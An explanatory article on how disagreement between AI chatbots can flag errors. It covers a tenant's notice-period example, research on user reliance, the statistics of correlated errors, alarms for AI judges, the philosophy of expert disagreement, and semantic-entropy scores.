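# Disagreement among AI systems as a warning of uncertainty

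## What the signal is and whom it serves

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sometimes give different answers to the same question. If two answers cannot both be true, at least one is wrong, and a user can see this without knowing the subject. Such a conflict between two or more AI systems is called the disagreement signal. Researchers have studied how many errors it reveals and what people do when they see it.

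Suppose a tenant in England learns that her private landlord wants to sell the flat. She asks two chatbots how much notice he must give her. One answers two months and the other four. Without being able to judge the law, she can still see that the answers conflict. The UK government's *Renters' Rights Act overview for tenants*, which covers the rules in force since 1 May 2026, gives a landlord's notice period as usually four months, but shorter on some grounds. North Devon Council's *Landlord FAQs* give four months for a sale. The government guidance also gives two months as the notice for a tenant leaving or a rent increase, so the wrong answer would seem plausible on its own.

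If both chatbots had answered two months, she would not have noticed anything wrong. A shared error occurs when two or more systems give the same wrong answer. The consumer organisation Which? found one in September 2025, when it put 40 questions to six AI tools. One question was about how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. The allowance was actually £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure.

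### Users who cannot check the answer

The signal might help people who would not spot the wrong notice period themselves. A housing solicitor has little need of it. Some users check an answer only when it looks odd, so they miss errors in well-written answers. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, reported verifying answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Users who did not verify at all appeared to skip checking mostly because they lacked knowledge of the field, so they would miss these errors too.

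*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily users miss a chatbot's errors. In the experiment, 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly each read one chatbot answer, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, even though the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. The gap stayed small when participants also saw a confidence label or a list of sources.

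In housing disputes, the damage can surface late. The University of Sussex describes a tenant who came to its housing clinic with nine legal claims that showed signs of AI advice. Her problems were real and her case was well organised, but only one claim, about the deposit, was feasible.

Many users can already get a second answer from another chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people from technology-minded online communities and found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more chatbots. The pattern also holds, less strongly, among the general public. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of US adults who ever use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports Pew's figure for adults who use any chatbot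 as 49%, which implies an average of more than two chatbots per user.

Using several chatbots doesn't mean asking them all the same question, though. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users in May 2025, looking things up online was the most common way of checking answers, and comparing several chatbots' answers was among the least common. Yet 77% thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about a legal matter. Which? advises consumers to try two or three tools. In its own UK survey, one in eight people always or often relied on AI for legal advice.

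### Where several answers come from

The tenant's two answers came from models built by different companies, and that kind of disagreement is the main subject here. She could also have asked one chatbot the same question five times. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so their answers can differ each time, and researchers often treat frequent repetition of the same answer as a sign that the model is confident.

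Asking one model the same question repeatedly can fail to expose an error, because a model that is confident in a wrong answer will give it every time. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested five fairly small models on ten tasks that call for long answers. They found that even when a model's own samples agreed closely, other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) similarly argues that a model's uncertainty often shows when it does not know an answer, but does not reveal confident errors, so a second model is needed to provide an outside view.

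Engineers also train groups of models, called ensembles, to do the same job and then combine their outputs. A common example is the random forest, in which many decision trees, each trained on a random portion of the data, vote on a classification. The user usually sees one combined result, perhaps with the ensemble spread, which is the range or variance of the members' outputs on that case. The members typically share a design and a pool of data, so they are not fully independent of one another. The value of the signal also depends heavily on how independent two commercial chatbots are, which is an open question.

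### Which differences count

Two chatbot answers almost never match word for word, but most of the differences are not contradictions. A useful test for contradiction is whether both answers could be true of the same person, on the same day, under the same law.

*AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reports on a small trial in which the estate agency 1st Avenue asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google AI Mode what to look for in a rented flat. Most of the differences the agency found were in detail, despite the headline. Only Claude's answer mentioned gas and electrical safety documents, and only ChatGPT's mentioned pests. A renter gains from reading both lists, but these omissions are not contradictions. The answers did differ on budgets, with one recommending about a third of take-home pay and another under 30% of gross income. Both figures are rules of thumb, so neither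 can be factually wrong.

One difference in the trial came closer to a real conflict. Claude's answer was that rolling tenancies had replaced fixed terms in England from 1 May 2026, while Google's was to check whether the contract was fixed-term or rolling. Claude's answer matches the government guidance for an ordinary private tenancy in England. ChatGPT's answer also included advice to check the length of the tenancy, but this advice was labelled UK-wide, and the Act's tenancy changes apply to England. Part of the apparent conflict is therefore about which country the question concerned.

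Differences like this one in how systems interpret a question are probably common in law. In a separate test, Which? found that chatbots tended to give American information unless the question made clear that the user was in the UK. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports that chatbots giving immigration advice failed to gather enough information about the user's situation and goals. When two systems make different assumptions about missing details, each can give an answer that is correct under its own assumptions but doesn't fit the user's situation.

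Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested for this problem in New South Wales tenancy law. Their scoring treats asking for clarification as the right response when a decisive fact is missing, and using law from the wrong jurisdiction as a serious failure even when the conclusion is right. They ran one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 questions. In its plainest configuration, the model reached the expected answer 82.3% of the time, but only 58.7% of its responses met all the criteria. A user who compares only the main answers of two chatbots would miss much of that gap.

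AI systems can disagree because their answers apply to different dates. If the question is about today, an outdated answer is wrong and its conflict with a current one is genuine. Which?, for example, found Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoting capital gains tax rates that had lapsed in October 2024. But the law can also differ from year to year, so conflicting answers may each be correct for a different year. According to the government's Housing Hub, landlords of existing tenants in student house shares could serve two months' notice between 1 May and 30 July 2026, but from 2027 must give four months to end a tenancy over the summer.

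Disagreement about taste or values doesn't indicate uncertainty. If the tenant asks whether she should fight the eviction or find somewhere nicer, two chatbots can give opposite advice without either making a mistake. But they can be wrong about the facts behind the advice, such as her chances in court, so disagreement about those is still a warning of uncertainty.

### Reliance, discrimination and calibration

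To find out whether a warning helps, researchers need to count not just how often people follow AI advice, but how often they follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance) and reject it when it is right (under-reliance). In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had participants decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with an AI model's verdict on the screen. The model was right on 15 reviews and wrong on 5. The counts below, for three readers judging a set of that size, are invented.

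| Reader | Follows right advice (of 15) | Follows wrong advice (of 5) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Final answers right (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 12 | 3 | 60% | 20% | 14 |
| Wary | 9 | 2 | 40% | 40% | 12 |
| Discerning | 12 | 1 | 20% | 20% | 16 |

The wary reader has less over-reliance than the trusting one but gets two more answers wrong, because she is more suspicious of all advice, including the right advice. She is no better at discrimination, the ability to follow right advice more often than wrong advice. The trusting reader follows 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong, a gap of 20 points. The wary reader's gap is also 20 points, and the discerning reader's is 60. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the reviews would score 15, better than either the trusting or the wary reader.

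Disagreement between chatbots could in principle help a non-expert tell right answers from wrong ones, provided that it occurs mostly when the first answer is wrong. Some disagreements will be false alarms, in which a second chatbot contradicts a correct first answer. A reader who then discounts the correct answer adds to her under-reliance. The signal's value depends on the proportion of false alarms and on how people respond to them.

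Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. A person who claims to be 80% sure of each of 20 answers is well calibrated if about 16 are right. The term also applies to a percentage that a chatbot attaches to its answer, though users may not read the number that way. Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the portion of the answer that was accurate, and one took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. A disagreement between two chatbots is cruder than a percentage, but it is harder to misread as a sign that the answer has already been checked.

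### The usual experiment

Most experiments on advice use a design psychologists call the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers a question, sees advice, and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used it with panels, in which one person sees separate advice from several AI advisers. In one task, participants read a short profile of an American from around 1994 and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, read each adviser's prediction with a short explanation, and then gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating. Each participant worked through 50 cases. The advisers were decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and a language model wrote their explanations.

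When a participant ends up agreeing with the AI, her first answer shows whether she changed her mind or already agreed. It also allows two finer measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often she switched when she began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she kept her answer when she began right and the AI was wrong. High scores on both mean she is good at telling when to follow the AI.

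Lu and colleagues deliberately did not ask participants for a first answer before showing them the AI's recommendation. They argue that in much real work the recommendation is on the screen from the start, and that RAIR and RSR ignore every case in which the person and the AI initially agreed. Their design is arguably closer to the tenant's position, since she had no view about notice periods before she asked. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks, who did answer first, were somewhat better placed than she was, since their first answers were right 64% of the time and guessing would give about half.

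### Warning and resolving

The conflict between two months and four is a good warning to the tenant that something is wrong, but it doesn't show her which answer is right. Both answers could be wrong, because a notice period, unlike the verdict on a film review, has more than two possible values. To settle the matter she needs more, such as a source, a convincing reason or a third opinion, and each of those can mislead her too.

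Automated systems can use disagreement to flag a question and leave the answer to another source. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* describes one such use, in which high disagreement between two models sends the question to a stronger one. The tenant can consult the government's guidance page or the charities it recommends, Shelter and Citizens Advice. A warning helps her a good deal if she can reach one of these before she starts packing, but much less if she must decide on the spot with only the two chatbots to go by.

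The experiments mostly put people in that second position. In the studies by Tsuchiya and Baba and by Lu and colleagues, every case ended with a choice between two answers. In one of Lu and colleagues' three experiments, some participants could request a second opinion, but it came from a peer rather than an expert, and those participants still had to choose between positive and negative afterwards.

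## Why disagreement proves an error and agreement does not

When the tenant's two chatbots contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong, but when they agree, they could both be right or both be wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, makes the same point about two experts who take a test. They cannot both have full marks if their answers differ anywhere, but if all their answers match, any score is still possible, including zero.

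Agreement can still be good evidence. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to estimate the accuracy of classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, without an answer key. The method assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, and that at least one must be wrong when their outputs contradict each other. On four data sets, its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. Agreement is weaker evidence when the models often make the same mistakes.

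### Two models and two possible answers

Call the chatbots A and B, and their error rates eA and eB. Let c be the joint error rate, the proportion of questions that both get wrong. When a question has only two possible answers, two wrong answers must be the same, so every joint error is a shared error and looks like agreement. The models therefore disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. A alone is wrong on a proportion eA − c of the questions, and B alone on eB − c. Adding these gives:

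rate of disagreement = eA + eB − 2c

A is right in the disagreements where B alone is wrong, so:

chance that A is right, given a disagreement = (eB − c) / (eA + eB − 2c)

Suppose that each model is right on 800 of 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, B misses 20% of the questions that A misses, so c is 0.04, or 40 questions. If their errors are correlated, c is higher. The table compares independent errors with a case where c is 0.12.

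| Outcome | Independent errors (c = 0.04) | Correlated errors (c = 0.12) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 720 |
| Only A right | 160 | 80 |
| Only B right | 160 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 120 |

With independent errors, the models agree on 680 questions and are right on 640 of them, or 94%. Disagreement flags 160 of A's 200 errors, or 80%. With correlated errors, the models agree on 840 questions and are right on 720 of them, or 86%. Disagreement then flags only 40% of A's errors.

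In both columns A is right in exactly half of the disagreements. This holds for any two equally accurate models, because each is wrong while the other is right equally often. Correlated errors make disagreements rarer, but each one is as serious a warning as before. A user would notice only that her chatbots agree more often, which might reassure her even though their agreement is now weaker evidence that they are right. Real models have correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

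Rearranging the first formula gives the joint error rate as the average error rate minus half the disagreement rate. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) proves this for collections of classifiers and points out that measuring disagreement requires no answer key. Suppose two models each scored 80% on an earlier test and now disagree on 16% of a new batch of similar questions. If each is still 80% accurate on the new batch, they are both wrong on 20% − 8% = 12% of it.

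Frequent disagreement is a sign of many errors when nobody knows how accurate the models are, but when their accuracy is known, it means that they share fewer of their errors. The same paper gives an upper limit on the error rate of a majority vote, equal to four times the members' average error rate minus twice their average disagreement rate. For a given average accuracy, this limit is therefore lower when the members disagree more.

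### Is disagreement more informative?

When two independent models, A and B, are each 80% accurate, disagreement is more informative than agreement in the sense that it changes the user's confidence more. Before the user consults B, A's answer has an 80% chance of being right. Agreement raises that to 94%, a gain of 14 points, and disagreement lowers it to 50%, a loss of 30.

Disagreement has the larger effect here because it is rarer. Before the user looks at B's answer, she cannot expect it to make her more or less confident on average. If she could, she should already have changed her mind. The gain in confidence from agreement, multiplied by the probability of agreement, must therefore equal the loss from disagreement, multiplied by the probability of disagreement. Here the models agree 68% of the time and disagree 32%, and both products are 9.6 points. The essay *Conservation of Expected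 Evidence* states the general rule that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other.

When two models agree less often than they disagree, agreement should change a user's confidence more than disagreement does. Suppose two independent models answer a hard question with eight options. Each is right only 30% of the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly, choosing each of the seven wrong options 10% of the time. Both are right 9% of the time and give the same wrong answer 7% of the time, so they agree 16% of the time and disagree 84% of the time. Agreement raises the chance that a given model is right from 30% to 56%, while disagreement lowers it only to 25%. A user who asks two weak models a hard question should therefore expect them to disagree, and learns little when they do.

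This result depends on the wrong answers being scattered, and often they are not. In the tenant's case, two months was a tempting mistake because it is a real notice period for other purposes. Suppose each model is still right 30% of the time but gives one tempting wrong answer 50% of the time, with the remaining 20% spread over the other six options. Even if neither model copies the other, they will agree on the tempting answer far more often than on the right one. When they agree, the chance that their answer is right falls from 30% to 26%, while each model's answer has a 32% chance when they disagree. A popular misconception is enough to make agreement a bad sign, and a user who does not know the subject cannot tell whether her question involves one.

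### When one model is stronger

Two chatbots are rarely equally good at a subject. Suppose A is 95% accurate and B is 60% accurate on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 questions, they disagree on 410. Those disagreements include 30 of A's 50 errors, but the other 380, or 93%, are false alarms about A's answers. A user who dropped A's answer whenever the two disagreed would usually be dropping a correct one.

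When errors are independent, the odds that A is right in a disagreement are A's odds of being right divided by B's. A's odds are 19 to 1 (95 to 5) and B's are 1.5 to 1 (60 to 40), which gives about 12.7 to 1. A second model as accurate as A would be much more useful than B. It would disagree with A on only 95 questions and catch about 48 of A's 50 errors, with about 48 false alarms instead of 380.

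The same 410 disagreements have a different implication for a user who started with B's answer. That answer had a 60% chance of being right, but after a disagreement with A it has only a 7% chance, so the warning is nearly always justified and she should switch. The signal's value depends on which answer she would otherwise have believed and on whether she knows which model is stronger. If she doesn't know, she has no reason to favour either answer, even though A is right in 93% of these disagreements.

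Correlated errors make the weaker model even less useful as a check. If B fails on every question that A fails on, and on many others, A is right whenever they disagree, so the disagreements are all false alarms about A and catch none of its errors. A cheap chatbot could be in this position if it has all the gaps of a better one and more of its own.

### A floor under the error rate

When two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so even a user who doesn't know how accurate either model is can conclude that their errors, added together, at least equal the number of disagreements. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023), a paper mainly about an experiment with conflicting explanations, states that the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two error rates. The two are equal when the models never err on the same question.

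If two chatbots contradict each other on 30 of 100 factual questions, they have made at least 30 errors between them. Their average error rate is at least 15%, and at least one of them is wrong on 15 or more questions. The 15% minimum applies to their average and not to each chatbot, since one could have made all 30 errors and the other none. It also holds for questions with more than two possible answers, where both chatbots may be wrong when they disagree. The count has to exclude pairs of answers that are correct for different countries or dates, because they don't contradict each other.

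Agreement on the other 70 questions doesn't rule out errors there, because both models could give the same wrong answer to every one. If the questions are yes-or-no, exactly one model is wrong on each disagreement, so the two models together could make anywhere from 30 to 170 errors. With more options, both models could also be wrong where they disagree, and the total could reach 200.

Knowing one model's error rate narrows the possible range for the other's. The difference between two models' error rates cannot exceed their disagreement rate, because every question that one gets right and the other gets wrong is a disagreement. If A has a known error rate of 5% and B disagrees with it on 41% of questions, B's error rate must be between 36% and 46%.

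Some researchers have tried to estimate error from disagreement. AIhub's *assessing generalization of sgd via disagreement* (2022) describes training the same neural network twice, with different random starting points and the data in a different order, and comparing the two versions' outputs. Under an added assumption about calibration, their disagreement rate equals their error rate on new data. When the researchers tested the networks on kinds of data that they had not been trained on, a similar pattern appeared for many pairs of data sets but not all. By the formula for two answers, disagreement between two equally accurate models equals their error rate only when exactly half of each model's errors are shared. Disagreement understates the error rate if they share more and overstates it if they share fewer. Someone comparing two commercial chatbots has even less reason to assume that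 exactly half of the errors are shared.

Disagreement also sets a minimum number of errors for a panel of models. At most one answer to a question can be right, so at least as many models are wrong as fall outside the largest agreeing group. With five models, a 4 to 1 split proves at least one error, and a 3 to 2 split proves at least two. If two models give one answer, two give another and the fifth gives a third, at least three are wrong. Suppose five models answer 100 questions and are unanimous on 60, split 4 to 1 on 25 and split 3 to 2 on 15. They have made at least 25 + 30 = 55 errors in 500 answers, so their average error rate is at least 11%.

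This count makes the most charitable assumption, that the largest group is always right. If four models share an error and the fifth is correct, the count records one error instead of four. Adding a copy of a model can also lower the estimate without providing any new information. Two models that disagree have an average error of at least 50% on that question, but adding a copy of one of them makes the split 2 to 1 and lowers the minimum to 33%.

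### Alarms for AI judges

Companies and researchers now often use AI models to judge the work of other models, and these judges need checking too. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, proposes an alarm that needs no answer key. The user first sets a standard, for example that each judge must be right on more than half of the items of every type. The program then goes through every possible count of each item type in the answer key and works out whether two judges could both meet the standard, given how many verdicts of each type they gave. If the key contained eight ties, for instance, a judge that declared only three could have identified at most three of them, and would fail. If no possible key lets both judges pass, at least one has failed. Provided that a correct key exists, the alarm therefore never goes off when both judges meet the standard.

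Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates the method on 25 items from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers or calls a tie. In the later of the two papers, GPT-4 chose the first answer 4 times, the second 18 times and a tie 3 times. The benchmark's creators, voting as a group, voted 5, 10 and 10 in the same order. The paper reports that these totals set off the alarm for any standard above 46%.

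The published totals do not seem to support that figure. Suppose the key contained 6 items where the first answer was better, 15 where the second was better and 4 ties. GPT-4 could have been right on 4, 15 and 3 of these respectively, and the creators on 5, 10 and 4. Both would have met a standard of 50%, or even 66%. They cannot both pass once the standard reaches about two-thirds, so the alarm is much less sensitive on this example than the paper suggests, although the logic of the method is unaffected.

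Totals can also hide disagreement. Two judges could each choose the first answer ten times and call ten ties without ever agreeing on an item, and an alarm based on totals would not go off. Comparing their verdicts item by item reveals the disagreement. By the tallies in *No-Knowledge Alarms*, the two graders gave different verdicts on 9 of the 25 items, so at least 9 of their 50 verdicts must be wrong. Judged against a vote of human experts, 21 were wrong. The minimum was correct but less than half the true figure, because the graders also agreed on wrong verdicts.

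Corrada-Emmanuel compares such alarms to smoke alarms, which cannot identify the cause of a problem or fix it. The judges may not even be at fault. The human experts behind MT-Bench agreed with one another only about 80% of the time, so some items may have no single right verdict. On such items, disagreement proves only that the judges and the supposed answer key cannot all be right.

### The novice and the two experts

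Philosophers studied the tenant's position long before chatbots. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other on a subject she cannot judge. Some philosophers hold that people may believe what others tell them unless they have a reason not to. Goldman points out that this principle does not help the novice choose. She may have some entitlement to believe each expert, but she cannot be entitled to believe both, because she can see that their claims are incompatible.

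*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two ways out: the novice can try to assess the issue herself, or she can assess the people testifying about it. Goldman looks mainly at how she might assess the people, and lists five kinds of evidence that she could use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- the number of other experts on each side
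- credentials and ratings from people qualified to judge expertise
- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' past records

A novice usually cannot check the premises of a technical argument, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Speed and polish are weaker signs, since a skilled debater can have both without knowing more. Bias is often easier to detect. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

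Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, although it is not obvious how a novice could check answers she did not understand. He replies that some claims become easy to check later. In 2001 only an expert could predict whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A novice who sees a forecaster repeatedly get such claims right has good reason to trust that forecaster's next one.

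Goldman's argument about the number of people who share a view applies most directly to agreement between AI systems. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a novice who has heard the guru should not become more confident when a hundred followers agree with him. A second person's agreement should raise her confidence only to the extent that this person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

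For the two models that are 80% accurate, the odds that A is right are 4 to 1 before we know B's answer. With independent errors, B agrees with A 80% of the time when A is right and 20% of the time when A is wrong. Agreement is therefore four times as likely if A is right, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. With correlated errors (c = 0.12), B agrees 90% of the time when A is right and 60% of the time when A is wrong, so the odds rise only to 6 to 1, or 86%. If B always copies A, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

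B need not be a perfect copy for its agreement to be worthless. Goldman uses the term "non-discriminating reflector" for someone who is just as likely to go along with another person's false belief as with a true one. Suppose B repeats A's answer 90% of the time, whether or not it is right, and gives the opposite answer the other 10%. Agreement leaves A's chance of being right at 80%, and so does disagreement. Every conflict between them still proves that one is wrong, yet it gives a user no new reason to doubt A. *Proof that an error exists somewhere is not always evidence against a particular answer.*

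Goldman concludes that a novice should not simply side with the larger group, because a smaller one may be more reliable and its members more independent of one another. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's argument. Coady argues that the principle that non-independent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal case for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The calculations above support a middle position, in which B's agreement adds something when the errors are correlated, but much less than an independent source's agreement would.

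### Disagreement between equals

A related debate concerns how people should respond when someone equally competent, whom philosophers call an epistemic peer, disagrees with them. In the best-known example, from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007), two friends work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times and usually agree, and when they differ, each has been right as often as the other. Neither is tired or drunk. Christensen argues that the first friend should become less confident in $43 and consider the two figures about equally likely to be right.

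This matches the result for two equally accurate models, where each is right in half of the disagreements. But a restaurant bill has more than two possible answers, so both friends could be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) allows for this in an example about two students who are equally good at mathematics and sometimes get different answers to their homework. When they have disagreed, each has been right 40% of the time, and neither has been right the other 20%. After a disagreement, each student should consider the two answers equally likely to be right, but her own more likely wrong than right. The same applies to the tenant's two answers, two months and four months.

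Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns Christensen's verdict into a general rule, the equal weight view. When you disagree with someone, your confidence that you are right should equal the chance you would have given beforehand of being right in such a disagreement. For models A and B, A's chance of being right when they disagree is (eB − c) / (eA + eB − 2c). The view allows unequal weights despite its name. Someone who expects to be right in 93% of disagreements with a weaker adviser should be 93% confident when one occurs.

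Elga's main argument is against favouring one's own side in a disagreement. Two friends judge a long series of horse races and keep naming different winners. As far as either knows, they start out equally good at judging, and nobody tells them the results. Suppose one of them is 70% confident of being right in each dispute. After many disputes, she would become almost certain that she is the better judge, simply by comparing their verdicts and supposing that her friend made most of the mistakes. Elga calls this absurd, since she has learned nothing about which horses won. A loyal user of one chatbot could make the same mistake by treating each conflict with a rival chatbot as another error by the rival.

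If two friends work out their shares of a modest dinner and one gets $28 and the other $280, the first can reasonably stay confident. Elga explains that the first friend would have expected to be right in a dispute where the other answer looked insane to her. A user can apply this to chatbots only where she knows enough to find an answer absurd, as she might with a restaurant bill but probably not with a notice period or a drug dose.

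The philosopher Thomas Kelly disputes the equal weight view. On his 2005 account, as Elga describes it, if one friend assessed the evidence correctly and the other made a slip, the first may keep her view and the second should change his. Giving everyone equal weight might require people to suspend judgement on most controversial questions, and Kelly's account avoids this. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents on such questions as peers, since they also disagree about many related matters. In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin defends the case for moving towards a peer's opinion after other philosophers had declared it hopeless.

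The tenant can ignore much of this dispute. On Kelly's view, the person with the better reasoning should stand firm, but the tenant has not reasoned about notice periods, has no opinion of her own to favour, and cannot tell which chatbot's reasoning is better. She can hardly avoid starting from the equal weight view unless she knows something about the two chatbots' records.

Both the equal weight view and the arithmetic of panels also allow many advisers to outweigh one. Elga considers someone who gets one answer to a sum while 99 peers get another, and concludes that she should become extremely confident in the majority's answer, provided the 99 reached it independently. If they had all copied one person's working, she would in effect be disagreeing with a single peer, and should still be unsure which answer is right.

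## Measuring disagreement between several answers

When there are more than two answers, they can disagree to different degrees. Suppose the tenant asks five chatbots her question. Three answer "four months", one answers "three months" and one answers "two months". To measure this 3-1-1 split, she or a program has to collect the answers separately, group those that mean the same thing, count the groups and calculate a score.

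Each chatbot should get the same question in a new conversation, without seeing what the others wrote. Even then, the form of the question can affect the answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested two OpenAI models on 48 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the options in different orders. GPT-4.1 kept the same top answer in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. If five chatbots all see the options in the same order, some of their agreement may come from an option's position in the list. Open questions avoid this problem but make the answers harder to compare.

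### Three scores for one split

The simplest score is the vote share, the size of the largest group (n₁) divided by the number of answers (N):

vote share = n₁ / N

For the tenant's five answers this is 3/5, or 60%.

Pairwise disagreement is the proportion of pairs of answers that conflict. For groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on:

pairwise disagreement = 1 − [n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + …] / [N(N − 1)]

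Five answers make ten pairs. The chatbots that answered four months form three agreeing pairs, so the other seven pairs, or 70%, disagree.

Entropy measures how hard it is to predict the answer of a chatbot picked at random. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the answers:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.442 + 0.464 + 0.464 = 1.37 bits. The table compares this with other ways five answers can divide.

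| Split | Vote share | Pairwise disagreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 80% | 40% | 0.72 |
| 3 to 2 | 60% | 60% | 0.97 |
| 3-1-1 | 60% | 70% | 1.37 |
| 2-2-1 | 40% | 80% | 1.52 |
| All different | 20% | 100% | 2.32 |

Vote share is the same for 3-2 and 3-1-1 splits, while the other two scores are higher for 3-1-1 because the answers are more scattered. Yet the leading answer can be more likely to be right after a 3-1-1 split. Suppose each chatbot is right 60% of the time, makes independent errors and spreads them evenly over four wrong answers. The leading answer then has a 94% chance of being right after a 3-1-1 split, but only 85% after a 3-2 split. Independent chatbots seldom make the same mistake by chance, so one answer with two votes is more likely to be right than either of two answers with one vote each, even when their chances are combined.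 Correlated errors would make both figures less reassuring.

Five answers are also a small sample. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found that the entropy was usually too low when they sampled only a few answers from a model, because some possible answers had not yet come up. One remedy comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. If k different answers appear among N, and f of them appear only once, the estimated total is kN / (N − f). For the 3-1-1 split this is 3 × 5 / (5 − 2) = 5, so two more answers might still turn up. The estimate is rough here, because the method assumes repeated draws from one source and the tenant asked five different chatbots. In McCabe and colleagues' tests on five fairly small models, two estimates of the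 number of distinct answers detected errors better than all but one of the other methods compared.

### Deciding which answers mean the same

Chatbots usually answer in sentences, so a program has to recognise the same answer in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) do this with entailment in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers belong to the same group only if each entails the other. "Your landlord must give four months' notice" and "You are entitled to four months' notice from your landlord" pass this test. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the resulting groups.

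Farquhar and colleagues applied the method to one model at a time, sampling ten answers to each question. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy score that ignored meaning. A program can group the answers of several chatbots in the same way.

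The two-way test is sometimes too strict. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some of its answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year, but not the other way round, so the program put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers did not conflict.

Long answers are harder still to compare, because they contain many claims and may agree on only some of them. Two chatbots could each give the tenant a page of advice, agreeing about her deposit but not her notice period. A program that compares whole pages can only label them the same or different, and either label would mislead her. Farquhar and colleagues instead split GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each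 question three more times, and the average entropy of the answers became the claim's score. The tenant can do something similar by hand by picking out the claims that matter to her and asking each chatbot about them one at a time.

The model that compares the answers can also make mistakes. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), Hoche, Guimard and Franchi tested the usual tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers, with a score of 1 meaning that two answers are the same. Entailment models gave an average of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital. Sentence encoders, which convert text into numbers that reflect its overall meaning, gave an average of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact but otherwise matched. An entailment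 model can therefore report disagreement between answers that agree, while a sentence encoder can miss a real conflict.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement that reads the question along with each answer. They trained it to place correct answers close together and wrong answers to the same question further away. With it, the best method reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. Much of the weakness of earlier scores therefore seems to come from how they compare answers, and less from the formula applied afterwards.

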